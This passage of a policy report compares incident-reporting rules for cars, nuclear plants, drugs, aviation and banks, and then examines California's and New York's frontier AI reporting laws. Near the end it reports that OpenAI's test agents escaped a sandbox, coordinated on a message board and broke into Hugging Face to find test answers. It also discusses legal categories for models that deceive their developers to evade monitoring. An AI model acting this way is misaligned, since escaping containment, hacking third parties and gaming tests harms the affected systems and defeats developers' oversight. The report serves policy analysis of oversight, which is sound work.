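The inspector general's auditors criticised the categories for reporting faults. A car may have more than 15,000 components, but manufacturers had only 24 codes for them. They could report a fault in an air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide. Some manufacturers also avoided the word "fire" in their technical reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead.

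NHTSA did little to check the data. It could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and the director of the defects office told the auditors that the agency relied on the "honor system". As their workload grew, staff also made fewer requests for supporting documents, from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014.

Honda left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports to NHTSA. Agency staff asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but NHTSA took no enforcement action until Honda admitted the omission in October 2014. In January 2015, Honda agreed to pay $70 million for that and other reporting failures.

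The regulator's staff analyzed even good data poorly. They ran statistical tests without first working out what the results would look like if no car had a defect, so they couldn't tell a real pattern from chance. Some of the people interpreting the tests had no training in statistics.

The regulator received more complaints than its staff could handle. In 2014 drivers sent in nearly 78,000, or about 330 per working day. One employee read them all first and spent about half of each day on other work, which would leave roughly 45 seconds per complaint. He forwarded about 10 percent of them to eight other screeners. He forwarded only 3 percent of the complaints received about the recalled GM cars between early 2013 and the recall. Three of the screeners who assessed air bag problems had no training in air bags.

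Managers also disagreed about how much evidence they needed to open an investigation. According to NHTSA's lawyers, the agency could force a recall by showing that a problem was severe and either showing that it was frequent or identifying its cause. The manager in charge of screening wanted evidence of severity, frequency and cause before proposing an investigation. Screeners therefore needed more evidence to propose an investigation than the agency legally needed to force a recall. The NRC similarly asked for more proof than the law required at Davis-Besse. About 70 percent of NHTSA's investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, which probably means that the office avoided uncertain cases.

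Better categories alone might not have led NHTSA to catch the GM defect, because staff already had the trooper's explanation in 2007. They also needed to understand air bags, and someone needed to take over when the screener left. GM shared the blame because it concealed what it knew. In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan for its investigators but still hadn't carried it out.

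### Crash reports within days

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies to the companies named in it, which numbered 106 by May 2026. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, is meant to do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention at all times.

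At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, as Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues standing general order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) explains. A 2023 amendment added a five-day report for less serious ones, according to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and dropped the one-day report:

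| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

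These thresholds leave companies little room for judgement. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the duty to report applies even if the system switched off just before impact. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including the news, even if it hasn't verified the facts. An aircraft manufacturer's 24 hours, by contrast, start only when it reaches its own conclusion. If a company later learns something important about a crash, it must update the report by the middle of the following month.

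NHTSA kept these rules unchanged in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, which is far fewer than the complaints it gets from drivers. Each report describes a specific crash. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to keep a few details confidential, including the written account of what happened.

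### From crash reports to recalls

The order's clearest success in starting an investigation is a small case involving Avride, which runs robotaxis in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened the investigation on 6 May 2026, after Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the case, lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. All 16 were reported under the order, and none came from drivers' complaints or early warning data.

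The crashes had caused only one alleged minor injury. NHTSA probably learned of most of them because automated driving companies must report even modest property damage. Staff watched a video of each crash and could see without a statistical test that the cars kept making similar mistakes.

On 19 August, three and a half months later, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. According to Avride's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), NHTSA asked about the crashes in June, and the company reviewed them together with its records of near misses and system disengagements. Its safety board then decided that the lane-change problem warranted a recall.

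It's less clear that the investigation made the cars safer. Avride said it had already solved the problem with software updates, which it finished installing on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened the case. In July, perhaps in response to NHTSA's questions, it released a further update to warn operators of a possible collision. The investigation did get Avride to declare the defect publicly and to report on the final update.

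Reports under the order had a smaller role in starting the investigation that led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA opened that investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Nearly all of these crashes happened before the order took effect, so NHTSA must have learned about them in other ways, and several had been in the news.

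The order then helped investigators see that the problem went well beyond emergency scenes. By the time they closed the case in April 2024, they had reviewed 956 crashes, using reports filed under the order, Tesla's data and other sources. They excluded about half, for example because another driver was at fault or they had too little information. They found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part.

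Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall, a software update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 because updated cars were still crashing. A standing duty to report is useful because the agency keeps learning about new crashes after the manufacturer says it has fixed the problem.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

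The order doesn't require companies to report near misses. In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions, so the order didn't require it to report these incidents. NHTSA had opened its investigation after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin supplied evidence from its bus cameras.

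On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether that recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The order therefore can't help NHTSA check this repair as it did with Tesla's, so NHTSA has to rely on schools, journalists and the public, or ask Waymo.

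Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that the company had issued a recall and paused freeway service after more than a dozen incidents. The cars had driven past signs showing that ramps were closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo doesn't have to report such incidents under the order either, unless a car hits something or contributes to a crash.

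In its May notice, NHTSA considered requiring companies to report near misses but declined because this would increase their burden. That is a fair concern, since a robotaxi may brake hard many times a day for reasons that don't matter. But it is odd that the current rules require a company to report a robotaxi that scrapes and damages a bollard, but not one that drives past children getting off a school bus. Adding a short list of specific violations, such as passing a stopped school bus, would cover the school bus case without requiring companies to report every hard stop.

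### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the deadline. Its initial reports described the first impact but left out the dragging, which its staff already knew about. That was the most important fact for the regulator. The human driver had caused the original collision, but the robotaxi then moved again with a person underneath it, and every car in Cruise's fleet might share that defect.

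Even so, the incomplete report contributed to an investigation. In mid-October, NHTSA began examining how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, based on two injuries the company had reported and two incidents agency staff had found in online videos.

California acted more forcefully, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its Department of Motor Vehicles found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, which it learned about from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

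Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to give the agency more information about its operations for at least two years. Two months later it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

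The fines were small for a company of GM's size. NHTSA can currently fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. Losing the permit was much more costly, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Reports on individual crashes are also easier to check than totals. Cruise's omission came out within weeks because officials could compare its account with a video. Honda left claims out of a long series of submissions, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until Honda admitted to the omissions, years after staff first asked questions.

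### Crash counts without mileage

Companies object that the published crash counts are misleading because they don't account for distance driven. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Avride, the company responded that its incidents relative to mileage had steadily declined, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

The counts also depend on how much each company knows about its cars' crashes. When NHTSA first published figures for driver assistance in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. Tesla had many cars on the road with these features, but it could also learn of crashes directly from the cars, while many of its competitors had to wait for customer complaints. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that better data can make a manufacturer look worse. Even Tesla missed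 many crashes, because it mostly received data when an air bag or similar device had deployed. NHTSA found that such devices deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

NHTSA responds that the order is an early-warning system and is not meant for comparing companies. In its May notice, it declined to collect mileage from every company because it can ask for the figures once it opens an investigation.

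This is a good answer when individual crashes show what went wrong. A falling overall rate, which Avride may well have had, wouldn't excuse a car that steers into the vehicle beside it. In the GM case, staff did compare complaints with the number of cars built. They found nothing unusual about the rate and took this as a reason not to investigate, though it gave them no information about why the air bags had failed.

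Without mileage, crash reports can't show whether a system is safer than a human driver or is getting worse as the fleet grows. NHTSA can demand mileage figures from companies, but researchers and journalists have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Waymo publishes its mileage, but outsiders can't compare other companies' crash rates unless those companies do the same.

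## Which design features made the reports actionable

Eight features of these four industries' reporting rules could explain why some reports led to action and others didn't. Three look necessary: staff with a duty to follow up on reports, legal power over every product of a type, and a way to check the firm's account. The other five are a clear reporting threshold, a fast first report followed by a fuller one, a scale that links seriousness to a response, penalties for not reporting combined with protection for reporting candidly, and data on exposure. Each of these five helped in some cases but made little difference, or did some harm, in others.

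| Case | What the regulator received | What it did | Likely deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee nozzle cracks, 2001 | One plant's report of a dangerous kind of crack | Questioned all similar plants within about six months | Engineers saw that other plants could have the same cracks |
| RotaShield, 1999 | 15 reports of blocked bowels | Advised doctors to postpone the vaccine | Records of doses given, and little harm in waiting |
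| Airbus A320, 2025 | Notice of one nose-down pitch | Issued a fleet-wide order in 29 days | Flight recordings and a cheap repair |
| Avride, 2026 | 16 crash reports | Opened an investigation, and a recall followed | A low, clear threshold |
| Cruise, 2023 | An account that left out the dragging | California suspended its permits in 22 days | Information from another agency |
| Davis-Besse valve, 1977 | An early version of the Three Mile Island accident | Investigated, but warned no other plant | Nobody had the job of warning them |
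| Davis-Besse lid, 2001 | False answers about past inspections | Let the plant run until February | No check on the answers and no fixed consequence |
| Surgical staplers, to 2019 | Tens of thousands of malfunction reports | Left staplers in the lowest risk class | Surgeons and researchers couldn't see most reports |
| A330 speed probes, 2008–09 | Repeated losses of speed readings | Ordered no change until after a crash | An untested assumption about pilots |
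| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | A crash, and a similar fault the day before | Gave pilots instructions but left the software in place | Another untested assumption about pilots |
| GM ignition switch, 2003–14 | Thousands of reports, a few naming the cause | Declined to investigate | Overstretched staff, and no successor for the one who noticed |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | No crash reports, because nobody had crashed | Investigated after a news story | A threshold that left out near misses |

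### Staff with a duty to follow up

The NRC investigated the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, but warning other plants was nobody's main job. NRC inspectors now review every written event report. The FDA must publish the safety signals it is evaluating, and it eventually resolves nearly all of them. Both agencies drop a case only when someone decides to.

NHTSA also had an office to review reports, but it was overstretched, and nobody took over the GM air bag case when the screener who had raised it left. Such an office needs enough people who understand the product and a rule for reassigning open cases when someone leaves.

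Wei and Heim give another reason to require regulators to follow up on reports. Regulators may avoid asking for incident reports if they think a long list of failures will make them look bad. They will find it harder to neglect reports that outsiders can count, as outsiders can with the FDA's signals. The FDA kept most of the reports on staplers to itself and did not change their risk class for years.

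### Power over every product of a type

Reports achieved much less where the agency receiving them couldn't make companies act. Before 2007 the FDA couldn't order a label change, and Vioxx went without a heart attack warning for about two years after a trial had found the risk. NASA can pass on a pilot's warning, but it can't make a manufacturer act on it. Regulators had the power to compel action in most of the failures as well as the successes, though, so that power can't explain the difference between them.

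Regulators often didn't need to use their power to order firms to act. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield and Avride recalled its software without an order. Firms are more willing to act when they know that a regulator can order them to.

Officials can also decide against using a power they have because they ask for more proof than the law requires, as they did at Davis-Besse and at NHTSA.

### A second source of information

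California learned from another government agency that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Investigators could read the A320's flight recorder, and a school district's bus cameras filmed Waymo's cars. Where regulators relied on a company's word, the company could mislead them for a long time, as Davis-Besse's owner misled the NRC and Honda misled NHTSA.

Avride is a partial exception, because NHTSA opened its investigation based entirely on crashes the company had reported. But NHTSA staff could watch a video of each crash, so they didn't have to trust the company's description.

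Regulators can get a second source with little effort from other people who saw the same event. Wei and Heim write that the FAA receives most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 percent that somebody else had also filed. Dixon and Frase (2024) compared health care, transport and cybersecurity in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* and concluded that mandatory, voluntary and public reporting each have serious gaps when used alone. They recommend combining all three and adding an independent board to investigate the most significant cases.

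More sources don't help if nobody studies them. The earlier A330 incidents held evidence of how crews reacted when the speed readings failed, but it was analyzed only after the Air France crash.

### Thresholds and deadlines

A clear threshold gives firms less room to argue that they had nothing to report. Plant staff can see that a reactor has tripped, but two repair stations can honestly disagree about whether a cracked bracket is "serious". Firms also exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim cite research on how car makers behaved when NHTSA's rules were unclear about which documents on defects they had to hand over. Manufacturers gave the agency confusing answers and denied that faults were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for those same faults.

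But a clear threshold can be in the wrong place. Everyone can tell whether a robotaxi has hit something, but because the threshold for reporting was a collision, Waymo didn't have to report driving past stopped school buses. Reports can also be useful when the threshold requires some judgement. Drug companies have to decide whether a side effect is more severe than the one on the label, and their reports still produce useful signals.

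Lowering the reporting threshold to include near misses can produce many more reports. Near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, according to one estimate that Wei and Heim cite. At that rate, a regulator that receives 100 reports of harm a year could expect up to 30,000 more. Near-miss reporting is therefore easiest to justify for a short list of specified events.

Deadlines mattered relatively little. EASA had known about the problem with the A330's probes for months, and NHTSA had the police report on the Cobalt for nearly seven years, so receiving the information a few days sooner would have changed nothing. The possible exception is Lion Air, where a crew encountered the fault the day before the crash. Even there, the crew left notes for the mechanics, but the notes were incomplete.

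The fuller report that follows a first notice is often more useful. JetBlue's report described one faulty computer that mechanics had already replaced. Another few weeks of analysis showed that thousands of aircraft had the same weakness. A fast first notice is still worth having, mainly because it lets investigators secure recordings and equipment before anyone erases or repairs them.

### Response scales and exposure data

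The FDA's timetable for label changes is the best argument for setting responses in advance, because it limits the kind of negotiation that kept Davis-Besse running. But officials also acted quickly on the A320 and RotaShield, where no rule required them to, so a preset scale of responses can't be essential.

A scale can make inaction look more rigorous than it is. On EASA's scale, the FAA's risk estimate for the 737 MAX would have justified a long wait before acting, but the estimate depended on a guess about how pilots would respond. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had the NRC's best rating while acid was eating into the reactor lid.

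Exposure data is most valuable when the harm also occurs without the product, as with RotaShield. It matters much less when individual crashes show what went wrong, as Avride's did. In the GM case it was counterproductive, because staff who already had an explanation of the fault took reassurance from an ordinary complaint rate.

### Punishment and candour

Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes how firms behave. Kesari's study of data breaches, which Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 percent on average where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general. Firms may have taken more care because they knew they would have to disclose any breach.

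The penalties in the car cases were less effective. Honda paid a penalty only after admitting it had left claims out of its reports. Cruise lost far more from California's suspension of its permits than from its fines. A firm that doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to fear a fine, so for penalties to work, the regulator needs another source of information.

Fear of punishment also makes people less candid. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report to NASA while still requiring airlines to report faults to the FAA. Drug law takes the simpler approach of not counting a side-effect report as an admission of blame.

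Protecting people who report doesn't guarantee that anyone will, as the railways' little-used copy of NASA's system showed. Wei and Heim attribute part of aviation's success to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. The FAA also runs another voluntary programme with labour unions. This kind of trust takes years to build, and a new regulator can't create it by rule.

### Overload in bank reporting

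Heavy penalties can also produce too many reports. Banking is the best-known example. US banks must generally file a suspicious activity report when they spot a transaction of $5,000 or more that may involve a crime. They send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury that shares them with law enforcement. Filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million (about 13,000 a day) in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

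Authorities seem to pursue only a small share of the reports they receive. In a survey of banks, the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* found that a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement in 2017. The institute represents banks, which would like to file fewer reports, and only some of those surveyed tracked follow-ups. European authorities investigated one in ten of almost a million reports from 2014, according to Reuters' *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*.

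The true share of reports that prove useful is unknown. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track it. Investigators can also look up a report without contacting the bank. They searched FinCEN's database, which holds other kinds of report too, 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6 percent had a main subject who appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7 percent had started from a filing. The reports are therefore much more useful for looking people up than for raising an alarm. Reports like these would be little help to a safety regulator, which needs to learn of dangers it doesn't yet suspect.

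Why do banks file so many? Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built a model in which the government fines a bank for missing money laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer. The bank will report even a transaction that looks clean if:

chance it is laundering × chance the government finds out × fine > cost of filing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the bank's checks classify 90 percent of all transactions correctly, whether clean or not. A transaction that passes the checks still has about a 0.11 percent chance of being laundering. If the government would uncover one in ten of the cases that banks don't report, and filing costs $50, the bank should report everything once the fine exceeds:

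$50 ÷ (0.0011 × 0.1) ≈ $450,000

When the bank reports only the transactions that its checks flag, about one report in 12 involves real laundering. When it reports every transaction, the figure is one in 100, and the government would do just as well by picking transactions at random. Takáts proposes smaller fines, or a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing weak ones.

US data up to 2004 fit the model. Fines and filings both rose steeply, while prosecutions for money laundering fell after 1999. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and results from Europe are mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that when the United States and the Netherlands both gave banks more discretion over what to report, American banks filed more reports of lower quality, while Dutch banks filed fewer reports, which seemed to be better.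 It credits the more cooperative Dutch legal culture, in which banks feared sanctions less. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase wasn't limited to poor ones.

A threshold that needs no judgement won't prevent overload either. US banks must report any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, a figure the Treasury set in 1972 and has never raised for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted about 167 million of these reports over ten years. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's main portal, although an estimated 96 percent of agencies used at least some. A threshold adjusted for inflation, about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut filings by at least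 90 percent a year. But when the GAO asked agencies about doubling the thresholds for both kinds of report, they were concerned about losing intelligence.

Nuclear plants also have a low reporting threshold, but the NRC isn't overwhelmed, because reactor trips are rare and a written report takes a lot of work. In Takáts's terms, the work acts as a fee. A regulator that makes reporting quick and easy, as NHTSA and the FDA do for the public, needs another way to keep up. The FDA's rule for drugs is a good example, since it requires urgent reports only for side effects that are both new and serious.

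### What cross-industry studies conclude

Wei and Heim make the broadest comparison. They cover nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care, and describe each reporting system along seven dimensions:

- its goal, either learning or accountability;
- who submits the reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
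- how far a risk must have developed, from a hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous;
- what the recipient does next, which may be to share the information, publish it, audit the firm or take regulatory action.

Wei and Heim don't recommend one design for every industry, because the right choices depend on the goal. Mandatory systems usually cover severe harm and send reports to a regulator. Near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the ones meant for learning. Eight of the nine industries have something beyond an independent database of incidents. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, especially one that can enforce the law. This evidence supports legal power and a second source of information,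 two of the features that look necessary here.

Only the last of the seven dimensions concerns what happens after a report arrives. The dimensions leave out staffing, response scales and exposure data, which explain much of what went wrong at NHTSA and the FAA. Wei and Heim deliberately picked industries with robust reporting and didn't weigh costs against benefits, so their study can show which designs are common among established systems, but not which ones cause regulators to act.

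### Why the evidence is weaker than it looks

The cases in the table have the same problem, since they became well known through a regulatory action or a scandal, and often a disaster. Regulators also rightly set aside many reports, which nobody writes about. Before the Air France crash, EASA's trust in pilots may have looked like hundreds of other sensible decisions. To measure what a feature contributes, researchers would need to track what happens to ordinary reports under rules with and without it.

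A few studies come closer to this. The study of FDA signals followed every signal the agency listed over 12 years, but couldn't include reports that staff had never picked out. Kesari compared states with different breach laws. Gara and colleagues compared banks before and after inspections, using uninspected banks to account for other changes. NHTSA's two systems operate under the same recall law. None of these isolates more than one or two of the eight features.

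Public accidents also moved regulators more than reports did in several of these cases. EASA banned the old speed probes after Flight 447, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after a second crash and after other countries had grounded it. Disasters, including Three Mile Island and the Firestone tyre failures, also led to many of the reporting rules. Still, Oconee, Avride and the A320 show that regulators can act on a report before anyone dies. Reports already on file may speed up the response to an accident, since officials can see that the accident wasn't an isolated event.

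Finally, these regulators were powerful before their reporting systems matured. The NRC already licensed every commercial reactor when it standardised event reports in 1983, and NHTSA could order recalls long before Congress created early warning reports in 2000. Both had engineers, lawyers and an industry used to dealing with them. The same reporting rules might achieve far less at an agency with none of these. The FDA's power to require label changes is an exception, because it came decades after side-effect reporting began. Label disputes can now end much sooner than the one over Vioxx did, though Vioxx is a single, atypical case.

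## Frontier AI incident reporting in the United States

California was the first state to require incident reports from the developers of the largest AI models. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Cal OES doesn't license AI companies and can't order one to fix a model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, but there is no federal equivalent.

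California's law had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials concluded that it didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, because of how the law defines an incident.

### Who has to report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can exceed this threshold by continuing to train an older model.

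A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large ones. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue therefore faces no fine under the act if it fails to report.

The computing threshold is hard to dispute because a company can add up the computing power used in its own training runs. The threshold will probably need to change as the technology does, so California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which has caused most of the problems so far.

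### The four categories of critical safety incident

Developers must report four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
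4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second and fourth categories depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

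- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This is a very high threshold. If a foreign spy stole the weights of the most capable model and nobody was hurt, the first category wouldn't apply. Under comparable rules, a nuclear plant would have to report a stuck valve only after it had injured someone. Only the fourth category can cover a near miss, and only if it involves deception.

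The other two states won't fill this gap, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act follows California's law closely but has a shorter deadline and higher penalties.

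| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
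| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline, according to Fischer and Presta.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York's 72-hour deadline may be less strict than it looks. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described it as starting when a company determines that an incident has occurred, much like the 24-hour deadline for aircraft manufacturers. On that reading, a company could spend a month deciding whether its model had been deceptive and still report on time.

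A California report needs to contain only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has the same list. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, and the same is true in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An AI developer could comply in a paragraph, far less than a nuclear plant must write in an LER.

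Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. Cal OES or the attorney general may then pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The act gives Cal OES no power to demand documents, inspect a company or restrict a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own published safety framework, but the act sets no penalty for the incident itself.

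California exempts the reports from its public records law because, the legislature reasoned, publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders may learn roughly how many incidents there were, but they won't be able to follow each one to its conclusion, as they can with the FDA's safety signals. New York also exempts its reports from public records requests, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

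A company that does not report an incident might well go unpunished. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on how the company is handling their concern. These protections help only if an employee recognises a violation, which is hard if the definition is unclear.

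New York's office should be better equipped than Cal OES. It can make rules, and large developers must pay assessments that cover its costs, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Those developers must also file disclosure statements with the office or pay $1,000 for each day they are late, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026)). The office will therefore at least know which companies should be reporting.

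### Summaries of risk from internal use

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Large frontier developers must therefore send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and explains in writing. Developers' published frameworks must also describe how they assess and manage this risk, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. New York's law requires similar summaries.

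This is the only regular reporting in the California act, and the state could learn of a danger from it before anything goes wrong. But the duty covers "any assessment", and the act doesn't set a minimum standard for one. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward a company for assessing its models less rigorously or not at all, because the company doesn't have to report dangers it hasn't found.

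Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the clause that lets it share incident reports with other agencies doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws limit sharing in this way. They reason that the summaries are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that federal agencies are better placed to use it. California seems to have chosen confidentiality in the hope that companies would be more candid, which is reasonable only if someone at Cal OES can act on the summaries.

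### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had detected and stopped the intrusion itself but did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents involved were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off. It had confined them to a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

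OpenAI later let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine what its agents had done. METR reported on 26 August that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI had limited the researchers to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The researchers had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had handled the incident.

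### Was it a critical safety incident?

The break-in injured nobody, so it can't fall into the first or third category. It also fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage required for the second. That leaves the fourth, which has three conditions that must all be met. Arnold and Llerena checked the break-in against them in July, using the facts then available.

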